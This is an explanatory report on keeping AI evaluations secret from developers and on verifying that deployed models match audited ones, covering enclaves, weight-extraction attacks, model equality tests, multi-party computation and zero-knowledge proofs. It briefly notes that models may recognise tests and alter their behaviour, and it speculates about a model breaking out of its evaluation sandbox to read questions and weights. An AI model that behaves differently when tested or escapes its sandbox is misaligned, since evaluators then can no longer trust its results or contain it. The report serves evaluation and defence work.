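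The output's recipient therefore matters more to the evaluator than its size. The evaluator already has the questions, so an answer that repeats one does no harm if only the evaluator can decrypt it. The parties can set a separate limit for each recipient, such as 1 megabyte for the evaluator and a single score for the developer. An accuracy figure on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, from 0 to 1,000 correct, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. A developer could write code that hides part of a question in the score, but it would get only about ten characters and ruin its own result. Repeated scores leak more, as a later section explains.

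### What each kind of output reveals

The evaluator usually wants more than a total. The table gives rough sizes for 1,000 questions, assuming each question and answer is about 200 tokens long. The figure for activations covers only the questions and assumes a model with 32 layers that passes 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next.

| Output | Size | What it gives the evaluator | What it exposes |
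|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 10 bits | Overall accuracy | Almost nothing, if released once |
| Right or wrong for each question | 125 bytes | Weak topics and suspicious questions | Which items the model failed, if the developer sees it |
| Full transcripts | 0.8 megabytes | The wording of every answer, for marking by hand | Much of the test's content, if the developer sees them; examples for training a rival model, if the evaluator misuses them |
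| All activations between layers | 52 gigabytes | Signs of knowledge or intentions that the answers don't show | The model's architecture, and possibly its weights |

Releasing only a total score protects both sides well, but it prevents the evaluator from investigating a surprising result. If the model scores 40% where everyone expected 70%, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is weak or the marking code is broken. Results for each question would help, because a marking fault might show up as repeated failures on questions in one format.

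If only scores leave the enclave, the marking also has to happen inside it. This is easy for multiple choice. For open-ended answers, the evaluator would have to load a second model into the enclave as a judge, and could not read the answers to check its verdicts. Trask and colleagues' diagram of their system shows only aggregate results leaving, but in the trial the evaluator's staff decrypted the answers and marked them.

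The activations take up more than three times as much space as the weights, so a size limit that lets them all out would also let out the whole model. If the developer grants this kind of access, it can't rely on a size limit alone.

### Recovering a model from its outputs

Developers have reason to be careful even with outputs that seem harmless. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out details of commercial models from the probabilities their APIs returned.

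A model's last step turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If g(p) is the internal list for a prompt p, the scores are

z = W · g(p),

where W is a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns. One early LLaMA model had 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096. Each prompt gives a list of 32,000 scores, but no more than 4,096 of these lists can be independent of each other. Every later list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore collect lists until new ones stop adding anything, and the number of independent lists is h, the model's width. The same lists reveal W itself, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

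The APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the likeliest tokens, but they let users raise the score of chosen tokens. By raising different tokens' scores until the API returned their probabilities, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of probabilities. They recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. They estimated that recovering the full final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

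The final layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights in that LLaMA model, and nobody could run the model with it alone. But the attack matters more inside an enclave, where the evaluator's code might have direct access to all the scores and could do the calculation there, releasing only the answer. A width of 4,096 takes 13 bits to write down, hardly more than a test score. The developer can prevent this by limiting which internal numbers the marking code can read.

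Full activations expose much more. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system that shows its users the numbers at every intermediate step, and does not claim to keep the model secret. Someone who knows what goes into a step and what comes out can solve for its weights using simultaneous equations. A step with 4,096 inputs needs about 4,096 independent examples, which 21 questions of 200 tokens each could supply.

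### Pour Demain's controlled access to internals

Evaluators want access to internals because a model's answers may mislead them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and adapt their behaviour. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank that timed an enclave on GLM-5.1, has argued for deeper access since at least 2025. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes the case for such access. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* summarises a Pour Demain policy brief that calls for "de facto white-box" testing, in which an evaluator would use white-box methods without holding the weights.

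McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the design in Pour Demain's white paper. The model runs inside an enclave, and the evaluator sends requests to a harness that allows four kinds of analysis. The harness can copy activations, or change them during a calculation to see how the model's behaviour shifts. If the model uses only some groups of its weights for each token, the harness can record which groups it chose. It can also calculate input gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affected the output. Separate controls restrict and monitor everything that leaves the enclave.

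The abstract *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture with much the same parts. It calls the harness an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which provides signals for analysis without revealing raw weights, and adds a "governed egress pipeline" to limit what an evaluator could extract. It gives three ways to deploy the system, each spreading trust differently among the parties.

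The design depends on how much of each signal leaves the enclave. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises its questions as a test could train a simple classifier on the activations inside the enclave and release one number per question. At two bytes each, 1,000 results total 2 kilobytes instead of 52 gigabytes, far too little to rebuild the weights. This works well when the evaluator knows in advance what to look for. But a researcher exploring an unfamiliar model usually wants to look at the raw numbers, try an idea and look again, and each attempt uses up some of the permitted output.

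Each kind of access also needs its own limits. A record of which weight groups the model used would reveal how many groups it has. In a simple model that multiplies its input by a set of weights, the input gradient equals the weights, so releasing it would reveal them. Adding random noise to the gradients may help. In INTCC's experiments, noise made gradients too imprecise for an attacker to reconstruct private training examples, but this doesn't establish that noise would protect weights. Noise would also make the evaluator's measurements less precise.

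Pour Demain has shown that existing tools for reading activations can run inside an enclave at a tolerable speed. Its abstract calls the enclave technology "production-ready", which is hard to accept without qualification after attacks like TEE.fail. The abstract also says the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

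### Tests that need tools or the internet

In the tests described so far, the model only answers questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agentic test gives the model a task and tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the model may take hundreds of steps. In an enclave with no network connection, the model can't use the live internet.

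The evaluator can instead put the whole test environment inside the enclave, with simulated computers, copies of software packages and saved web pages. This suits programming tasks and many hacking exercises. But it gives both sides much more software to review, and the model can only read web pages that were saved in advance.

The tools can instead run on the evaluator's own machines, with every command and reply encrypted between them and the enclave. The developer still can't read the test, but more data leaves the enclave. If 100 tasks take 100,000 tokens each, the commands and reasoning come to about 40 megabytes. The parties could raise the limit to 50 megabytes, which is still only enough to leak 0.3% of the weights of an 8-billion-weight model. The connection would also have to stay open throughout the test, which makes a slow leak easier to hide.

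Live web access is the hardest thing to allow while keeping a test secret. A model that searches for a phrase from its task sends that phrase to the search company, and a filter can't reliably distinguish a harmless search from one that reveals the question. If Google's model used Google's search engine, the developer would receive the phrase directly. Evaluators could reserve web access for tasks they are willing to retire afterwards.

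Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous hacking abilities. They suggest that if the model altered its weights, its test harness or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But ordinary attestation measures the enclave only at start-up, so a separate program would have to keep checking for later changes and shut the machine down if it found any. The enclave's encryption also doesn't confine a program that is already inside. A model that broke out of its sandbox could read the questions and its own weights, with only the network controls and the output limit left to keep it from sending them out.

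## Linking a score to the model that people use

When a double-blind evaluation ends, the enclave deletes its copy of the weights and the evaluator keeps only the results. The developer later offers the public a model with the same name. An evaluator who never saw the weights can't tell whether this is the model they tested.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to switch models after an audit. The version that does best in the audit may not be the one customers find most useful, so a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a more obliging one. The tested and deployed models can also differ by accident, for example if an engineer deploys the wrong file.

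The simplest check would be to rerun the test on the public model, but that would send the secret questions to the developer's servers in readable form, which the enclave was meant to prevent.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

A mismatch of this kind became public in April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of a new model family, advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

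The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 model ranked second on LMArena. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

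The two ranks probably exaggerate the difference in quality, because models far apart on the list often have similar scores. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to fifth. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

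The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a listed score for an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the entry if the two differ, and it marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena can retest models because its visitors write the questions, so it has no secret test to protect. An evaluator with a secret test would have to rely on the written confirmation alone.

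### Three signed records

The Attestable Audits design by Schnabl and colleagues replaces that confirmation with records that an enclave signs. Its three protocols, Prepare, AttestableAudit and Inference, each begin with attestation, before anyone uploads anything.

Prepare deals with models that are too large for the enclave that will run the audit. Developers can shrink a model by quantization, storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The developer uploads the full model, and the enclave compresses it, hashes both versions and signs a statement containing the two hashes. It then encrypts the compressed model and returns it to the developer. The signed statement goes into a transparency log, a public register where any later change to an entry would be noticeable. Anyone can then check that the model with the second hash came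 from the model with the first.

In AttestableAudit, the developer uploads the compressed model and the evaluator uploads the test and the marking code. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, so that neither party's files can interfere with the measurements, and produces a single overall result. It then publishes a signed record of the result and the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone reading these records can see that two models were given the same test without learning its contents.

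For inference, a new enclave downloads the earlier records and includes them in its own attestation. The developer uploads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the records. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous, the user can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the audited model was driving at the time of an accident.

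The text describes a record that covers the result, but the published pseudocode for AttestableAudit signs only the two hashes and publishes the result alongside them. In a system built exactly that way, someone who intercepted the record could change the score without invalidating the signature. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out protection against replayed messages, which a real system would need.

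Even with the log, a developer could repeat an audit until it gets a good score and hide the bad ones. Published results for the same model carry the same hash, which lets a reader find them all, but the developer could change a single weight between attempts to give each one a new hash and hide the link. If the developer runs the machine, it could also cut the network connection before a bad result is published. An evaluator can guard against both by keeping its own list of every audit it took part in.

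### What the prototype cost

To test the design, Schnabl and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke harmful replies). The table compares the enclave with two ordinary CPU set-ups and a GPU.

| Set-up | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
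|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 4 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | 4 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary CPU, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 4 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU | 16 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

An audit happens once, so an evaluator can tolerate a slow enclave that costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, but the Inference protocol has to run for every user. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes nearly two minutes. Each session also starts in a fresh enclave with blank memory, and copying the model into it can add up to two minutes.

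GPU enclaves make this far more practical. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a Llama 3 model of the same size on one H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced total output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a GPU version to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. They also wrote that GPU enclaves couldn't span several chips, but Pour Demain's trial has since used eight H200 GPUs. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is persuading companies to offer attestation, since a developer would have to move its whole public service into enclaves to give every user this guarantee.

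### Auditing a compressed model

With the Prepare record, a developer can serve the full model to the public based on an audit of the compressed one. The record proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two models behave alike. Results from the prototype were mixed on that point, though Schnabl and colleagues call the audit a valid approximation.

On MMLU, the compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 points below the full model on the GPU. Much of the gap seems to come from answers that the marking program couldn't read. With those answers excluded, the compressed model scored 57.4%. The GPU run also allowed longer inputs, and three runs of the same compressed model differed by as much as four points, so compression can't explain the whole gap. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, which counted only readable answers, a 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit model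 scored 57.5%.

The toxicity results are harder to use because the rates of 2.4% and 2.6% correspond to only 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. With so few cases, even a difference of a full percentage point could easily be chance. An evaluator would need thousands of prompts to show that compression had left a rare harmful behaviour unchanged.

If compression makes a model slightly worse at everything, an audit of the compressed model for dangerous abilities will underestimate those of the full model. A developer could choose heavy compression to get this result, and the record of origin would still be valid. The evaluator should therefore agree to the compression method in advance, and ask for the full model when the test is meant to find the upper limit of its abilities.

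### What a weight hash misses

Even without compression, matching hashes only show that two weight files are identical, while the product people use includes much more than the weights.

| Change after the test | Does the weight hash change? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation) | No | Alter tone, refusals and willingness to help |
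| Removal of a filter on questions or answers | No | Let harmful answers reach users |
| Different sampling settings, or less computation per question | No | Make answers more random or less accurate |
| Addition of web search or other tools | No | Give the model abilities the test didn't cover |
| Further safety training | Yes | Change behaviour, sometimes on unrelated topics |
| Rounding of a single weight | Yes | Almost certainly nothing |

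System prompts can greatly change how a model responds. Cai and colleagues told three models from other companies that they were LLaMA, built by Meta, and the models then usually identified themselves that way. The audit prototype used its own prompts, including an instruction in capital letters to reply with A, B, C or D only. No commercial chatbot runs with that instruction, so a model may behave differently in the audit than it does in public use.

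Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The prototype used temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas a public service might use 1. Developers can also vary how much computation a model spends on each question. A model could think for ten minutes per question in the test and ten seconds in the product, and still have the same hash.

The hash is also stricter than it needs to be, because any update to the weights breaks the link to the audit, and developers update their models often. For safety tests, evaluators often need the version without safety training. Its weights differ from the public model's, so the hashes can't match even when the developer is honest. Schnabl and colleagues note that the Prepare step could also cover further training. An enclave could then certify that the public model is the tested one plus a particular round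 of safety training, although the evaluator would still have to test whether that training worked.

A fuller record would include a hash of the weights together with the system prompt, filters, sampling settings and list of tools. The enclave's attestation can cover anything that runs inside the enclave, but the record would not cover a filter on another server or anything the developer adds between the enclave and the user.

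### Comparing answers instead of files

An evaluator can also compare how the two models behave. This doesn't require the public service to run in an enclave or the developer to cooperate after the test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a statistical question of how likely it is that a batch of answers from a reference model and another from an API came from the same source.

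Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore measures whether answers differ more between the two batches than within each one. It gives two answers a similarity k according to how many positions have the same character or token in both. The distance between batches P and Q is

MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q).

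Suppose two answers from the same batch match in 24% of positions on average, but two answers from different batches match in 21%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.06. To find out whether chance could explain this, the evaluator shuffles all the answers into two random batches and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 0.06 or more, the evaluator concludes that the sources differ.

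With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected compressed and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It could also detect a single pass of further training on 1,000 examples. Training on computer code detectably changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that small updates can affect a model's output on unrelated subjects.

Gao and colleagues then examined 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did. A failed test is not evidence of fraud, because a programming error or undisclosed compression could produce the same result. Percy Liang, one of the three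 researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose the connection and say the company didn't see the results before publication.

The method suits a double-blind evaluation because it needs only answers from the tested model. While the model is in the enclave, the evaluator can give it 25 ordinary prompts alongside the secret test and keep 250 short answers, about 50 kilobytes of text. After the release, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public API. The secret questions never leave the enclave. Both runs must use the same system prompt and sampling settings, or the comparison will show a difference unrelated to the weights.

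*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to closed models by comparing "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer commercial models, with the official versions. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's versions on two benchmarks.

### Providers that try to pass

These results come mostly from providers that weren't trying to deceive an auditor. Cai and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version, the equality test flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. That detection rate is much lower than the median that Gao and colleagues report, so an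 evaluator should measure the test's sensitivity on models similar to the one being evaluated before relying on it.

A provider could also recognise the evaluator's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Well-known benchmark questions are easy to recognise, so the 25 prompts should look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts. The evaluator should also replace any prompts it has already used, so it needs to collect answers to a larger stock of prompts while the model is still in the enclave.

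Other checks are also unreliable on their own. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing, but the programs did no better than guessing. Compression barely changed benchmark scores either. A 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Checking for identical answers can wrongly flag a model that hasn't been changed. With randomness switched off, none of 100 answers from the APIs the researchers tried exactly matched those from the same model on their own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

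The probabilities a model assigns to each word are more informative, but many APIs don't reveal them, and the auditor needs access to the reference model for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a newer statistical test and tries it on models that have been compressed, trained further or replaced entirely. A better test can catch more substitutions, but it still relies on the answers that the provider chooses to send. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore warns against treating a pass as proof that the provider is serving the model it claims to.

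Regular checks also raise false alarms. An evaluator who tests an unchanged model every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year. Gao and colleagues surveyed 31 services using a 1% level, repeated each test ten times, and failed a service only if at least half the repeats found a difference. An evaluator whose test finds a difference could ask the developer to load the public model into an enclave and compare its hash with the one from the audit. The developer could still load the audited model instead of the public one, unless the public service runs in an enclave that attests to its weights.

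## Cryptographic methods that need no trusted hardware

Cryptographic protocols can keep the two secrets apart, whereas an enclave has to hold both in one place. In multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator each keep their secret on their own computer, exchange numbers that look random, and learn only the result.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products. Suppose the developer has one weight, w = 7, and the evaluator has one input, x = 5. As in the earlier key-splitting example, only remainders after dividing by 97 count. The developer picks a random number, 60, as the first share of its weight and keeps it. It sends the evaluator the second share, 44, chosen so that the two add up to 104, which leaves a remainder of 7. The evaluator splits its input in the same way. As with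 the key, one share alone reveals nothing about the number that was split.

| Number | Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 7 | 60 | 44 |
| Input, x | 5 | 81 | 21 |
| Random number, a | 20 | 50 | 67 |
| Random number, b | 33 | 90 | 40 |
| Product of the random numbers, c = ab | 78 | 11 | 67 |

To add the weight and the input, each party adds the two shares it holds. The developer gets 141, or 44 modulo 97, and the evaluator gets 65. These add up to 109, or 12 modulo 97, which is the right answer.

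To multiply them, the parties use a, b and c, whose values neither of them knows. They subtract their shares and exchange the results, which reveals two differences, d = w − a = −13 and e = x − b = −28. The differences don't give away w or x, because a and b are random. The product is then

wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.

Each party computes c + db + ea from its own shares, and the developer also adds de. The developer gets 36 and the evaluator gets 96, which add up to 132, or 35 modulo 97.

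In a real test, the parties would keep the 35 hidden, use its shares in the next step, and combine shares only at the end. They can also mark the answers inside the protocol, so the only number anyone sees is the fraction of questions the model got right.

Someone has to supply a fresh a, b and c for every multiplication. A helper who supplied them and also saw the difference of −13 could work out the weight. The helper must therefore not see the values the two parties exchange, or the two parties have to generate the numbers jointly, which takes longer.

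### What the parties have to accept

The developer's and evaluator's computers have to carry out the same sequence of steps, so the evaluator learns the model's architecture. Rajore and colleagues note this limit for EzPC, the multi-party system in their TRUCE platform. A developer that treats its architecture as a trade secret may refuse to take part for this reason alone. An enclave can hide both the architecture and the weights.

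The most efficient protocols also assume that both parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Protocols that tolerate cheating exist, but they move far more data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training an eight-layer image network this way could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in cloud fees. Testing a model takes much less computation than training it, but still carries the overhead of guarding against cheating.

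Even a protocol that catches cheating during the calculation doesn't check each party's inputs. The developer could split the weights of a different model into shares, and the calculation would still run correctly. To rule that out, the developer would have to publish a hash of its weights in advance and prove that the shares match it.

Some steps in a language model are harder to hide than addition and multiplication. For example, the computation often depends on whether a number is positive, and a party that holds only the share 36 can't tell. Sigma, the protocol that EzPC uses for language models, splits the function for such a step into two keys. Each party applies its key to the same disguised input and gets a share of the result. The parties need new keys for every run of the model.

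### The TRUCE measurements

TRUCE can run the same test on a trusted host, in an enclave or with multi-party computation, so the three methods can be compared directly. Rajore and colleagues used one cloud machine with an H100 GPU for the trusted host and the enclave, and two such machines with a 24-gigabit connection for multi-party computation. The table gives times in seconds per sample.

| Model | Trusted host | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Slowdown against trusted host | Data moved for the whole test |
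|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 965 times | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata (Hindi language) | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 1,461 times | 75.7 TB |
| Llama2-7B (language) | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 232 times | 199 TB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 598 times | 3.2 TB |

For Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the enclave added about 1% to the time. Running the test's 5,153 samples would take less than five minutes on the trusted host or in the enclave and about 17.5 hours with multi-party computation. The first two arrangements moved 25.5 gigabytes of data, nearly all of it the model. Multi-party computation moved about 7,800 times as much data.

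The slowdown of 232 is the lowest in the table. Llama2-7B and Airavata are about the same size and took nearly the same time with multi-party computation, but the trusted host ran Airavata six times faster than Llama2-7B. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how fast the ordinary version runs.

Rajore and colleagues call the overhead "tractable", which is fair for this test. LAMBADA, the benchmark they ran on Llama2-7B, requires the model to predict only the last word of a passage. To write a 200-token answer, a model has to run about 200 times. At 12.27 seconds per token, the evaluator's 1,000 questions would take 28 days, although reusing earlier results can shorten this.

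Data transfer is another obstacle. Each Llama2-7B sample required sending about 39 gigabytes between two machines in the same cloud. At 400 megabytes a second, that would take more than a minute and a half. If the parties used different cloud companies and paid about 9 cents a gigabyte, the rate implied by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' estimate, moving 199 terabytes would cost about $18,000.

*FuseFSS* (2026) still treats Sigma as the strongest earlier protocol among those that split functions into keys. It runs BERT-large, a model with about 340 million weights, in 26% less time than Sigma, not counting the time needed to prepare the keys. If the same saving applied to Llama2-7B, multi-party computation would still be about 170 times slower than a trusted host. At that speed, it suits multiple-choice tests of small models but not long answers from a commercial model.

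### Running a model on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, in a simplified version of the encryption method RSA, you encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Multiplying these encrypted values gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. That is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Someone can therefore multiply the original numbers without knowing either of them, and only the holder of the decryption key can read the result.

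This version handles only multiplication and is easy to break. Modern methods also handle addition, but each operation introduces a little noise into the encrypted numbers, and too much noise makes the result unreadable. "Levelled" methods work for a number of steps fixed in advance. A deeper model needs more steps, which makes the encrypted files larger and the calculation slower.

The evaluator would send encrypted questions, and the developer would run its model on them and return encrypted answers. The weights would stay with the developer, who would never see the questions. But the evaluator couldn't tell which model had produced the answers.

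*pvCNN* (2022) uses a proof to let users check a model's reported performance without seeing the weights or the test data. Testers publish a commitment to their test data and store an encrypted copy on a public server. The developer downloads the copy, runs the first part of its model on it, and proves that it did the calculation as promised. The design can then re-encrypt the output so that a separate service provider can read it. The developer and the testers still depend on this provider because it can decrypt intermediate results.

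*pvCNN* works with convolutional networks, which mostly recognise images and are far smaller than commercial language models. Its cryptographic design hid both the tests and the model before Bucknall and colleagues wrote that research on cryptographic audits had protected only the model. Their criticism applies to the better-known proposals that rely on zero-knowledge proofs alone.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

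A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Take the puzzle of finding which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The answer is 7, since 2⁷ = 128. Someone who knows this can prove it without giving the answer away:

1. The prover picks a random number, 4, and announces 2⁴ = 16.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3.
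3. The prover calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and answers 3, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The checker confirms that 2³ = 8 matches 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8.

The random 4 disguises the 7 in the prover's reply. With numbers this small, the checker could find both by trial and error, so real proofs use numbers that can be hundreds of digits long. A prover who doesn't know the answer can prepare for only one challenge, so the chance of passing is 1 in 11 here and practically zero with the larger numbers. The prover can also replace the challenge with a hash of the announcement, so that anyone can check the proof later.

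A more general kind of proof, called a zk-SNARK, can cover a whole model. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, then proves that weights with this hash give a given answer to a given question. To make the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a large table of whole numbers, with rules that link the cells. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3, rounded down, the developer fills in a remainder of 2. The rules require that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. The proof shows that every rule holds without revealing the weights.

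### Proving a benchmark score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm the scores of models with secret weights. The developer proves separately that the model produced each answer, and can publish these proofs together. Doing so reveals the answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model, so the developer can instead make one further proof that reveals only the accuracy. This still reveals the general type of architecture.

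These proofs are quick to check but very slow to make. For a small language model with 250,000 weights, each token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove and 2.7 seconds to check. The proving software also needed a 219-gigabyte key. An image model with four times as many weights took only 142 seconds to prove, because it performs fewer operations. At 46 minutes each, proving one-token answers to 1,000 questions would take 32 days, though the developer could divide the work among many computers.

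Researchers have since built proof systems specifically for language models, such as zkLLM, but *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) still lists zkLLM's delay as a concern. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive".

South and colleagues suggest that a developer answer public requests at once and supply a proof only when a user challenges an answer. If the developer secretly sent 20% of requests to a cheaper model, 20 random challenges would detect this about 99% of the time. This would be much stronger evidence than comparing writing styles, as long as the developer can't predict which answers will be challenged. The check also has to allow for small rounding differences and for randomness in the model's choice of words.

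These proofs require some trust in how their public parameters were generated. In one common version, anyone who knew the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use parameters generated by more than 75 participants, and the setup is secure if at least one of them was honest. Another version of their system needs no such setup.

### Why the developer still sees the test

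Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' ZkAudit system also covers training. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later send any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted images. The developer runs it and publishes the output with another proof.

In audits of small models, checking whether a film recommender had unfairly buried an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. A copyright search through about 1,000 training images cost $108, and an audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The same approach could be used to look for test questions in training data, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than a model's answers. Commercial models also have far longer training runs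 than these small models.

A secret test would not stay secret, because the auditor sends the function to the developer, who can read the 1,000 questions if the function contains them. South and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the prover's secrets from the checker, but the prover has to know everything that goes into the calculation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that both proposals let the developer see the whole audit.

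South and colleagues suggest publishing only a hash of a private test, so that outsiders could confirm that two models took the same test. But whoever makes the proof still needs the weights and the questions in readable form, so a regulator that made the proofs would be acting as a custodian.

A proof also can't show that the developer kept no copy of the questions, because it only shows that a calculation was correct. Bucknall and colleagues propose cryptographic guarantees against logging as future research and know of no existing attempt to provide them.

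Zero-knowledge proofs can still protect a single score. If the developer publishes a hash of its weights before receiving the questions, the proof shows that the score came from a model the developer couldn't have tuned to those questions. But because the developer sees the questions, the evaluator has to retire them afterward, and the method can't be used for dangerous ones. Replacing the retired questions is expensive unless software can generate new ones.

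### P4Bench: public problems and secret answers

*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) publishes the problems and keeps only the answers secret. Developers run their own models and submit zero-knowledge proofs that the answers are correct. Anyone can check the proofs without learning the answers. Zhao and colleagues want to remove the need to trust an organiser to validate hidden problems, run the test, mark it and report the scores.

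They use two kinds of problem that are hard to solve but easy to check. One is the puzzle about powers described above, with much larger numbers. The other, Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of finding true and false values for variables that meet a list of conditions. If the conditions are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C", then setting A and C to true and B to false meets all three. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try, but anyone can check a proposed solution in moments.

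The proof covers only this final check, not the model's calculation, so it takes far less work than proving billions of multiplications. The developer reveals neither its weights nor its architecture. In experiments with leading models, the benchmark could distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Zhao and colleagues describe making and checking the proofs as practical.

The saving weakens the evidence, because a valid proof shows that someone found a correct answer but not that the model did, or how many attempts it took. A developer could use ordinary puzzle-solving software, or let the model try thousands of times and submit its one success. Ruling this out would require a supervised test or a proof of the model's whole calculation.

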